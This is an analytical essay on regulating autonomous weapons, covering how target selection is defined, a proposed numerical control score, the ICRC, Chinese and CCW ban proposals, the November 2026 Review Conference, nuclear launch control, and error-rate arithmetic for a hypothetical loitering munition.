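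Tan wants the Pentagon to state how tightly bounded a group must be. A useful test would be whether anything besides their type connects the vehicle the drone hits to the one the officer chose. If another drone has followed the tanks continuously and passes on their positions, the officer's choice still determines the target. If the only connection is that both vehicles are tanks, the software has chosen a new target.

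Even in a single attack, people and software can share the task of selecting targets. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Tan, the drones could also identify and prioritise targets themselves and keep going after losing the signal.

### What it means to select a target

Experts disagree about the V2U, a Russian attack drone, because "autonomous" can mean different things. Tan cites Ukrainian intelligence, which called it an autonomous loitering munition, and reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" right after saying that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. These statements are compatible only if the word has two meanings. It can mean that a drone picks its own target, or that someone can give the drone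 a goal and leave it to work out the route, the target and the method of attack.

Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), compares several definitions and finds a similar split. The Directive's definition is broad enough to include the Phalanx, which was built in the 1970s without AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise observes that such definitions include mundane weapons that are decades old. Some academic definitions are much stricter. One requires a system that can change its own internal states to reach a goal, which Schraagen takes to mean that it learns. Another requires a system to keep itself going in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. By that standard, there are no autonomous weapons today. Schraagen warns that a rule based on a strict definition would miss countless "highly automated" weapons that are just as lethal. So if a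 manufacturer says that its drone isn't autonomous, the buyer should ask which definition the manufacturer is using.

Schraagen also separates two meanings of "selecting a target". The Directive covers what happens after someone activates the weapon. By then, programmers have already made a selection by writing the target profile. In this earlier sense, people select the targets of every existing weapon. Schraagen calls this *bounded autonomy*, meaning that a weapon chooses only within limits that people set during design and mission planning. Looking only at what happens after activation would be like blaming a nurse for a medication error that the whole organisation of the hospital produced.

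Schraagen goes too far in concluding from this that the difference between a guided missile and a loitering munition is superficial. The programmers of the example munition chose a class, armoured vehicles, but something still has to decide that a particular object belongs to it. These two choices can go wrong separately. If the munition destroys an armoured ambulance, the software has correctly recognised an armoured vehicle, and the people who wrote the profile have failed. If it destroys a tractor, the recognition has failed, though the profile may be fine. A good description records both choices and who or what made each.

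### Software that draws up the list

Horowitz and Kahn divide the use of force into three stages: the decision to start an operation, the targeting process, and the use of a particular weapon. Decision-support systems such as Maven are part of the targeting process. Horowitz and Kahn say these systems are not weapon systems, because people decide whether to pass the targets on to the weapons' operators. The Directive covers only weapon systems.

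The Directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly covers software that points out possible targets to an operator or ranks targets the operator has selected. If that software is part of a weapon, it must meet the Directive's requirements for testing and clear displays. Oddly, if the same program runs on a server at headquarters, the Directive does not apply to it, although other rules may.

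The program at headquarters can matter more. Suppose it examines 400 vehicles in a day's aerial images and gives an officer a list of 12. The officer studies all 12 and approves six. This is a real decision, but nobody has looked at the other 388 vehicles. One of them might be a fuel truck parked far from any house, while a truck of equal military value on the list is parked beside a school. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. The officer cannot do that if the safer target is not on the list. If the unit then attacks the six with weapons labeled semi-autonomous, the label may reassure people about human control even though a program ruled out most of the possible targets.

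CSIS would close the gap by extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that orders strikes by itself, but not the program in the example, because an officer approves each target. CSIS adds that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would then fall under the Directive, but this is a much broader test and might include software that schedules fuel deliveries. Tan sees a similar problem with what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. It is not clear how these agents would be classified under the Directive.

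Treating such software as a weapon might get it tested more thoroughly, but an approver would still have to find out how much of the choice it leaves to people. That means asking how many candidates the software discards, what rule it uses to discard them, and whether the officer can look at them.

### A numerical score for control

Some approvers would still like a number, so that they can compare systems. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, offer one for state cyber weapons that choose their own targets, which are also outside the Directive. They give a weapon five marks between 0 and 1, multiply each mark by a weight and add up the results:

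**Control score = 0.25 × Understand + 0.25 × Predict + 0.30 × Override + 0.10 × Time + 0.10 × Audit**

*Understand* measures how thoroughly the state studied the weapon's behaviour before using it. *Predict* is 1 if the state could list all the targets in advance and 0 if it cannot see how the weapon selects them. *Override* is 0 if nobody can abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a communication channel that may fail, and 1 if an operator can always abort. *Time* depends on how long people have to reverse an action after seeing it. *Audit* is 1 if logs survive and someone outside the unit can review them. Stuxnet, the worm that attacked Iranian centrifuges, gets 0.60, 0.55, 0.29, 0.35 and 0.30 on these measures, and an overall score of 0.44.

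A weapon passes if its score is above a threshold:

**Threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)**

Here π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set R at 15, which gives a threshold of 0.875 when π is 0.85. All eleven real operations they examined fail, with scores between 0.19 and 0.66. An imaginary defensive system with strong oversight passes with a score of 0.91.

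The main weakness is the choice of weights. Nayak and colleagues report finding no published study that asked people to weigh these five dimensions against one another, and they call their own weights illustrative. They give override the largest weight, 0.30, because the EU's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system. That emphasis supports a large weight, but not that exact number. No court has adopted their value for R.

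Adding the marks together can also hide a serious defect. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks on everything except Override, where it gets only 0.60. It scores 0.88 and passes, although the threshold is based on an Override mark of about 0.93. They therefore require a separate check of each mark. An army could also gain 0.10 by keeping perfect logs where it had kept none, the same gain as raising Override by a third of a point. Logs help investigators find out who was responsible for a wrongful strike, but they do not prevent it. The formula therefore sets how much accountability can make up for a loss of safety, and Simpson and Müller disagree with Amoroso and Tamburrini about how to weigh the two.

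The threshold also gives a strange result at the top of its range. For a target that is certainly civilian, π is 1 and the threshold is 0.98, so a system with a perfect score would pass, even though the law forbids attacks on civilian objects however well the attacker controls the weapon. Nayak and colleagues do say that passing does not prove compliance.

Nayak and colleagues also tested whether other raters would give similar marks, using three separate instances of a large language model. The instances agreed closely with one another. They marked the real operations even lower than Nayak and colleagues had, and they gave the imaginary system between 0.80 and 0.82, so the only system that had passed now failed. Its lead over the real operations is more secure. In the original marks, its lowest is 0.85 and the highest for any real operation is 0.70, so it ranks first whatever the weights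 are. An approver can make that comparison from the separate marks, without the total.

### The example munition, function by function

A table of functions keeps its entries separate instead of adding them up. This table describes the three versions of the example munition when an officer sends it to search an area for armoured vehicles.

| Function | No radio link | Abort button | Approval required |
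|---|---|---|---|
| Define the target profile | Programmers, before deployment | Programmers, before deployment | Programmers, before deployment |
| Choose the area and time | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Search for vehicles | Software | Software | Software |
| Recognise a vehicle as armoured | Software | Software, though the operator may notice a mistake | Software, then the operator checks the picture |
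| Choose which vehicle to attack | Software | Software | Software proposes one, operator accepts or refuses |
| Judge the danger to civilians | Officer, by forecast before launch | Officer before launch, then the operator from the video | Officer before launch, then the operator from the picture |
| Start the attack | Software | Software, unless the operator aborts | Operator |
| Steer and detonate | Software | Software | Software |
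| Stop an attack under way | Nobody | Operator, while the signal lasts | Nobody, unless designers add an abort button |
| Decide what happens if the signal fails | Does not arise | Designers, in advance | Designers, in advance: no approval, no attack |

In the version that requires approval, nobody can call the drone back once the operator has said yes, even if a bus pulls up beside the tank. Neither the version's place on the ten-level scale nor its category in the Directive shows this gap. With the abort button, the operator can still call the drone back, although the Directive classes that version as the more autonomous weapon. A designer could include both the approval step and the abort button.

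For the version without a link, the row on civilians lists the officer, but the officer's judgment may be 40 minutes old when the drone strikes. An entry should therefore give the time of a decision as well as the person who makes it.

The table also has to start early enough to show whether software helped choose the search area. If a decision-support system suggested the area, the second row should read "software proposes, officer accepts" for all three versions. This would not change any version's category under the Directive.

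## Ruling out some weapons and uses entirely

Once an approver knows what the machine decides in a given use, they check whether any rule forbids that use outright. Many governments favour a *two-tier approach*, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. A banned weapon would stay illegal even if its engineers had tested it thoroughly and its operators were careful. Armies could use the others within limits on, for example, where and for how long a weapon searches for targets.

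A ban works best against a danger that is much the same everywhere. If a weapon threatens civilians in a city but nobody in a desert, a total ban would also rule out harmless uses. Drafters can avoid this by banning a use instead of a weapon, but then someone has to judge each use, and the ban starts to look like regulation. The main proposals handle this problem differently, and some of their bans forbid very little.

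### What the Red Cross would ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", and another on autonomous weapons designed or used "to apply force against persons".

A weapon can be unpredictable because of its software, for example if it keeps learning after testing, or because of its surroundings. The ICRC's wording covers both, since it applies to how an army uses a weapon as well as to the weapon's design. The same munition might therefore be legal in one place and illegal in another.

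On a strict reading, the word "explained" would extend this ban to nearly every weapon with modern recognition software. Such software learns from examples, and its engineers often can't say why it classed a particular vehicle as armoured. The word "sufficiently" allows a milder reading, in which it is enough to know how often the software makes mistakes and under what conditions.

But a weapon with a known error rate can still be too dangerous to use. Suppose the example munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for an armoured one, and the mistakes are independent. If two civilian vehicles cross the search area, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2%. If 500 cross it, the chance is over 99%, so the munition will almost certainly destroy a civilian vehicle unless it finds a real target first. The officer can predict this result without knowing which vehicle will be hit. On the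 milder reading, the ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore not prohibit this launch, though the ordinary duty of distinction would.

The ban on targeting people is easier to apply because it depends on the target profile. The ban would probably not apply to the munition while its profile is armoured vehicles, but if programmers changed the profile to human bodies, the ban would cover it everywhere, even in a desert where the only people are enemy soldiers. The ICRC's reasons are legal as well as ethical, since a sensor may not detect that a soldier is surrendering or badly wounded.

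### China's five characteristics

China proposed a different line in a July 2022 working paper to the CCW. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should ban, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, and on a plain reading a weapon must have all five to qualify.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example munition with no radio link |
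|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No person intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes, after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only what it recognises as armoured |
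| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, its target profile is fixed |

Critics object that China's ban covers almost nothing. A drone with no radio link that attacks every warm body it finds, whether soldier, nurse or child, would be much worse than the example munition. It would have the first four characteristics, but if its software never changed, it would lack the fifth and the ban would not cover it. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. No rational commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since it might attack its own side and nobody could switch it off.

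The objection is correct about the ban, but the other half of China's paper is stricter than critics tend to notice. It says acceptable weapons must always be under human control, comply with humanitarian law, and allow people to suspend them at any time. The example munition is not acceptable if it has no radio link, because nobody can suspend it. It isn't unacceptable under the paper's definition either, and the paper does not explain what states should do with weapons in neither class. China's policy would be stricter on this munition than US policy if China treated the conditions for acceptable weapons as binding. If it treats only the ban as binding, it can support a prohibition without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

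### The CCW draft and the text that states adopted

From 2024 to 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems worked on elements of a possible agreement. The prohibitions in its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as of 18 December 2025, show how a two-tier agreement might look.

The first prohibition covers autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. Another forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Both repeat existing law. A supporting clause bars states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, apart from the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

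The remaining prohibition is the closest to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. It forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Unlike the ICRC's ban, it does not require that the effects can be explained, but it does require that they can be limited. The officer who launches the example munition among 500 civilian vehicles can anticipate the harm but cannot limit it after launch, so this prohibition would probably cover a case that the milder reading of the ICRC's ban does not.

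The draft does not ban targeting people, but it says states "should" restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this recommendation would rule out targeting soldiers, though the drafters may not have meant that. In August 2026 the ICRC urged the group to keep everything in its latest draft and add a prohibition on weapons that target people directly.

The group adopted its final text without that prohibition on 4 September 2026. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the ICRC found that the group had also dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for it. In the ICRC's view, the experts could not agree on what to prohibit or restrict and only confirmed general principles of the law.

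The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting held the following week, records how governments saw the result. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. France was happier with the text, describing it as a double approach with clear prohibitions, but noted that it lacked the December draft's limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. France and the ICRC can both be right if the remaining prohibitions only restate existing law.

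The new text does contain a definition that every member of the group accepted, which the US delegation said had long eluded them. The lawyer Aurel Sari examines its wording in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that is "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without its operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data. Sari thinks the new wording might make such a station part of the weapon and subject it to legal review, although the group's chair said the meaning had not changed.

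On Sari's reading, headquarters software that draws up target lists might also count as part of a weapon if it feeds an autonomous one. That would partly close the gap that CSIS criticized in US policy. It would also leave approvers unsure what counts as part of a weapon, since a network's components can change from one attack to the next.

The example munition fits the definition if it has no radio link. It also fits if the operator has only an abort button, because it can attack without any action by the operator. The version that requires approval should fall outside the definition, since 日本時事新聞 reports that the text excludes attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing. But if a unit can turn off the approval step in software, the munition is still "capable of" attacking alone, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the definition covers it.

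### The American and Russian case for existing law

The United States and Russia see no need for new bans. In a working paper dated 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the US government argued that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its humanitarian argument from 2018 and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

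Russia went further at the September meeting transcribed by the United Nations, saying it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. It called human control important for compliance with humanitarian law but wanted each state to choose the form that control takes. The US delegation at least wanted the experts to detail further how the law applies to these weapons and what measures states should take.

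Existing law already forbids the worst cases, including the drone that attacks every warm body, but it doesn't settle how much an officer must know before starting a 40-minute search. One army could launch the example munition beside a town and another could refuse, with both sincerely claiming to follow the same rule. This is why Austria warned in September of a "myriad" of national interpretations. The American worry about outdated rules is a fair objection to banning a particular technique, but a weaker one to banning the targeting of people, because new technology won't change what a person is.

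This table compares the proposals, using the version of the munition without a radio link.

| Proposal | Armoured-vehicle profile, empty desert | Armoured-vehicle profile, near a town | Profile changed to people, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | No ban | Ban if the officer cannot predict its effects well enough | Ban |
| China, 2022 | No ban, but not "acceptable" | No ban, but not "acceptable" | No ban, but not "acceptable" |
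| CCW draft, December 2025 | No ban | Ban if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No specific ban |
| CCW text, September 2026 | Existing law decides | Existing law decides | Existing law decides |
| United States and Russia | Existing law decides | Existing law decides | Existing law decides |

An abort button would not change the ICRC's answers. Under China's scheme, it could make the munition acceptable, but only while the signal lasts. The version that waits for approval would avoid every ban in the table that applies only to autonomous weapons, because a person selects each target.

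The ICRC's ban on targeting people is the only one of these bans that definitely rules out a munition at the design stage. The others either depend on where an officer will launch the weapon or cover features that few armies would want.

### Whether a ban on targeting people could work

One objection to this ban is that the line between people and objects is artificial. Soldiers travel in trucks and carry rifles, so an army could write a target profile for rifles and claim it was attacking objects. Drafters could close this loophole by treating anything people wear or carry as part of the person, but crewed vehicles are more difficult. If the ban included them, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's stricter scheme suggests, it would cover the example munition and most other anti-tank weapons that select their own targets. If it excluded them, it would protect infantry from autonomous attack but not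 tank crews.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that states can prohibit a weapon based on what sets it off. The ban covers mines that explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, but not mines set off by a vehicle or by a soldier's command. More than 160 states have accepted these definitions. A similar rule for drones could let software select vehicles as targets but require a person to select human targets.

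Enforcement is a bigger problem. One drone can carry either target profile, and a unit can replace the software in minutes, so a foreign inspector learns almost nothing from looking at the airframe. But a government's own reviewers can read the profile, and investigators can sometimes work out afterwards what a weapon was looking for. Any rule about autonomy has this weakness, which makes cheating easier but does not leave honest armies in doubt about what they may do.

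A ban would also have military drawbacks. A sentry gun that guards a border against infantry would always need a person to approve its fire, and a swarm that hunts infantry would need operators even when the enemy jams their radios. Fibre-optic cables, which both sides in Ukraine use to fly drones, keep operators connected despite radio jamming, but they limit a drone's range and can snag or break.

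Governments probably would not accept that disadvantage. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work as a rule for designers and officers, but states that expect an invasion may not keep it.

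### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Many wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, which is how the convention adds rules on a particular weapon. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. In October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained.

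Delegates considered three main proposals. The seven states wanted a protocol within a year, as Magnus Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, proposed taking until 2028. Løvold described this as a one-year extension of the seven states' deadline in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States wanted a five-year mandate for a non-binding document.

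| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how members did so. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed the operative parts of Schialer's proposal to mark them as disputed. On Friday, supporters of a treaty first offered to negotiate a "framework protocol" and then an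 instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions.

At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer committed states to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

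Løvold reports a rumour that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. This may have been a bargaining tactic, but the refusal fits Russia's stated position. Russia sees no case for new restrictions, so it has little reason to accept a word that implies it is working towards them. The US objected to binding rules, and Løvold says that American delegates also helped to weaken the text. The final wording suited them because it leaves a non-binding document possible.

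Members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. According to 日本時事新聞's account of the adopted document, the instrument must specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The experts must also consider whether states need to codify or develop the law. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. In 2028 they must submit a report to the CCW's members that recommends a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

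This is some progress because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. The conference also endorsed the experts' September text. But the experts must adopt their report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028 as easily as either could block negotiations in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

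In 1995, CCW members set a precedent for a ban by adopting a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had used them. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol. Governments did not depend on those lasers for defence, whereas several armies already depend on drones with some autonomy.

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty should now pursue one elsewhere. They could finish sooner without Russia's veto, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. South Africa, which wants binding rules, warned in September that moving the talks could split the effort. Anyone who has to approve a weapon before 2028 has no new international ban to apply and must rely on existing law and national policy.

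### Nuclear launch

Governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit to autonomy in the case of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In December 2024 the US Congress made it policy, in section 1638 of its annual defence act, that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

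The preference for human control is strongest for decisions to launch nuclear weapons. One mistaken launch could kill millions of people and start a war that nobody could stop, so even a very low error rate would not justify letting a machine decide. Governments would also lose little from a ban. An army at war may attack hundreds of targets a day, but a national leader might have to make this decision once, if ever, and leaders do not want to give up so much power to software.

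The best argument for automating nuclear launch is speed. A missile from a nearby submarine can arrive in little more than ten minutes, and a country might fear losing its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation. It could reportedly pass on launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership, but most accounts say officers in a bunker still had to act. A country can also reduce the pressure to respond quickly by hiding some of its missiles in submarines, which survive a first strike and let its leaders wait.

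The agreement is political, and governments have been reluctant to let others define it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, calling for people to keep control of such systems. More than 100 states voted for it, but Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had already accepted the basic principle in its own policy.

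The Biden and Xi statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that detects an attack or advises a leader how to respond. The Pentagon went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" matters because a leader with ten minutes to decide depends on what the warning system reports. In September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. If software had passed the warning straight to the Soviet leaders, they would still have controlled the launch, but nobody would have questioned the alarm before it reached them.

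## Limiting autonomy by target, area, time and surroundings

Most weapons that select their own targets fall outside any ban, so the approver has to decide where, when and against what an army may use them. Two American weapons show how much depends on the setting. In 1979 the US military fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the deep ocean floor that released a torpedo at any hostile submarine it heard. After the 1991 Gulf War it developed LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for ballistic missile launchers. Both selected their targets without a person. But CAPTOR ignored surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. LOCAAS passed its tests but never entered service. Defence leaders worried that it would attack the wrong thing, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer,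 according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper by former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

The example munition raises the same problem even when its software stays the same. Its search for armoured vehicles endangers only enemy crews over an empty desert, but over farmland at harvest time the software must distinguish armour from combine harvesters and grain lorries.

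### Limits on the weapon, the surroundings and the operators

At a June 2019 workshop held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, experts worked through realistic hypothetical attacks on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the target profile, the sensors and the presence of civilians, and found that no single set of controls suited every case. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) draws on the workshop to sort the possible controls into three kinds.

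Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where and for how long it may search, and how much explosive it may use. Designers can also load a list of places it must never strike, such as schools and hospitals, and add a fail-safe that makes it stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area. The type of target matters a great deal because a warship will still be military when the weapon finds it, whereas enemy soldiers may have left a house an hour before the weapon strikes it.

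Limits on the surroundings keep civilians and the weapon apart. An army can restrict the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out while the weapon is active. Air defence crews, for example, radio civilian aircraft and ships to warn them away. Armies have also put fences and warning signs around minefields, but these protected civilians so poorly that many states agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines.

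Limits on how people work with the weapon let someone approve its attacks or watch it and intervene. These limits depend on a working radio link, a display that shows the target's surroundings, and enough time to react.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three kinds of control, in a mix that depends on the case. If one is weak, the others have to be stricter. For example, an enemy may be able to take away the operator's veto by jamming the radio, so the target profile and the fail-safe must be good enough without it. They would accept an unsupervised weapon only where it attacks objects and the other limits make the user reasonably certain that no protected person or object is at risk. Weapons that attack people would always need closer human involvement, because a soldier can surrender at any moment.

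The user has to be reasonably certain at launch. Some lawyers think an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues think it begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it directly endangers anything in the area that fits the target profile. On their view, the example munition's whole 40-minute search is one attack.

The workshop's experts disagreed about whether armies could eventually leave more of the judgment to better software and relax these limits, but both sides accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum.

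### Whether anyone has to watch

The seven principles CNAS proposed for American forces overlap with this scheme. They require whoever authorises or operates a weapon to know how it is likely to perform, what it is meant to attack and whether civilians are present, and they require the weapon to stay within authorised limits of space and time. Boulanin and colleagues think the law seems to require supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings, but CNAS's principles make it optional. Under those principles, a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough to meet the standard of human judgment, and the weapon may then find, classify and strike its targets on its own.

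CNAS argues that supervision cannot be compulsory, and gives the example of the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003. It releases 40 small submunitions, each of which looks for an armoured vehicle and attacks it within seconds. If people had to approve every strike, the bomb would need 40 operators. CNAS adds that commanders who could not meet such a rule might use unguided weapons instead, which would probably harm more civilians.

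This is convincing for the CBU-105, which covers an area of about 460 by 150 metres around a group of vehicles that a person has chosen. The example munition searches an area nearly 300 times as large for up to 40 minutes, and nobody has chosen the vehicles in it. A single operator could watch its video for as long as the link worked. LOCAAS is a closer comparison, and American leaders decided not to field it. A data link would have let someone check on LOCAAS during a long search, but it would also have raised the weapon's cost and given the enemy something to attack.

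### The chance of hitting the wrong vehicle

Numbers make it easier to judge a search area. Suppose again that the munition mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armour and that its mistakes are independent. This time it searches an area with three civilian heavy vehicles per square kilometre and sees each of them once. How testers could establish that 1% is a separate problem. The chance that the software gets all of *n* vehicles right is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

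**Chance of at least one mistake = 1 − 0.99ⁿ**

The full 20 square kilometres contain 60 such vehicles, which gives a chance of about 45%. Limiting the same software to an area of 2 square kilometres, which contains six, lowers the chance to about 6%. This table adds two other settings, with invented densities.

| Setting | Civilian heavy vehicles per km² | Search of 20 km² | Search of 2 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
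| Desert track | 0.1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| Countryside | 3 | 45% | 6% |
| Industrial edge of a town | 50 | Over 99% | 63% |

A search of 20 square kilometres in the desert is much safer than a search of 2 square kilometres beside the town, so an approver who sets only a maximum area does little to limit the risk. It would be better to limit the number of civilian vehicles the munition is likely to encounter. An officer who would accept a 5% chance of a mistake could allow five, which in the countryside means an area of about 1.7 square kilometres. The law doesn't name an acceptable percentage, and the officer would still have to weigh the likely harm against the value of the target.

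Better software would also help. To reach 5% over the full 20 square kilometres, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about 0.085%, a nearly twelvefold reduction. This supports the experts who expect limits to relax as technology improves, although more accurate recognition would not protect a family parked next to a real tank.

The munition can explode only once, so if it attacks a tank first, it no longer threatens other vehicles in the area. Suppose there is one tank in the 20 square kilometres, the software always recognises it, and the munition comes across the 61 vehicles in random order. It will destroy the tank about 75% of the time and a civilian vehicle about 25% of the time. In a 2-square-kilometre box that contains the tank, the figures are 97% and 3%. The munition is most dangerous to civilian vehicles when there is no tank, because it keeps searching until it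 attacks one of them by mistake or runs out of time.

A small box therefore helps only if the officer has good reason to think the tank is in it. An officer with no idea where the tank was could divide the countryside into ten boxes and send a munition to each. The ten munitions would almost certainly destroy the tank, but they would hit 0.56 civilian vehicles on average, compared with 0.25 for one munition searching the whole area.

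By the same rough arithmetic, an operator with an abort button who caught half of the software's mistakes would reduce the chance of a wrong strike over 20 square kilometres from 45% to 26%, assuming there was no tank to find. Cutting the area to 2 square kilometres would reduce it to 6%, even without an operator.

### Mistakes that happen together

These figures depend on mistakes being independent, which they often aren't. A single cause, such as snow or an unusual type of vehicle, can make recognition software misidentify many vehicles at once.

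Suppose the software makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but misreads 10% of civilian vehicles on the tenth, when the sun is low and the vehicles are muddy. Its average error rate is still 1%. On that tenth day, the chance of at least one mistake is 99.8% if the munition searches all 20 square kilometres, and 47% even in the 2-square-kilometre box. The earlier answers of 45% and 6% are therefore too high for the nine good days and too low for the bad one.

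The problem gets worse when an army launches many munitions running the same software. Suppose ten munitions each search a separate 20 square kilometres of countryside that contains no armour. The chance that every one hits a civilian vehicle would be about 1 in 2,700 if all mistakes were independent, but it is about 1 in 10 when mistakes cluster on the bad days. Human gunners can also share a mistake, for example after a bad briefing, but they are less likely to all fail to recognise the same things.

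Errors may also depend on the type of vehicle. If the software misidentifies only tracked excavators, which make up 1% of heavy vehicles, a search is dangerous near a quarry but safe far from any building work.

An approver should therefore ask for separate error rates by light, season, terrain and type of vehicle, and forbid launches in conditions the testers did not cover. An officer can check for known causes of error, such as snow or a quarry, before launch. A sensible precaution against errors with unidentified causes is to launch one munition and find out what it hit before launching nine more.

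### The reported attack near Bakhmut

Ukraine may already have let software choose human targets inside a set area. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front in 2024 in a "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the attack near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

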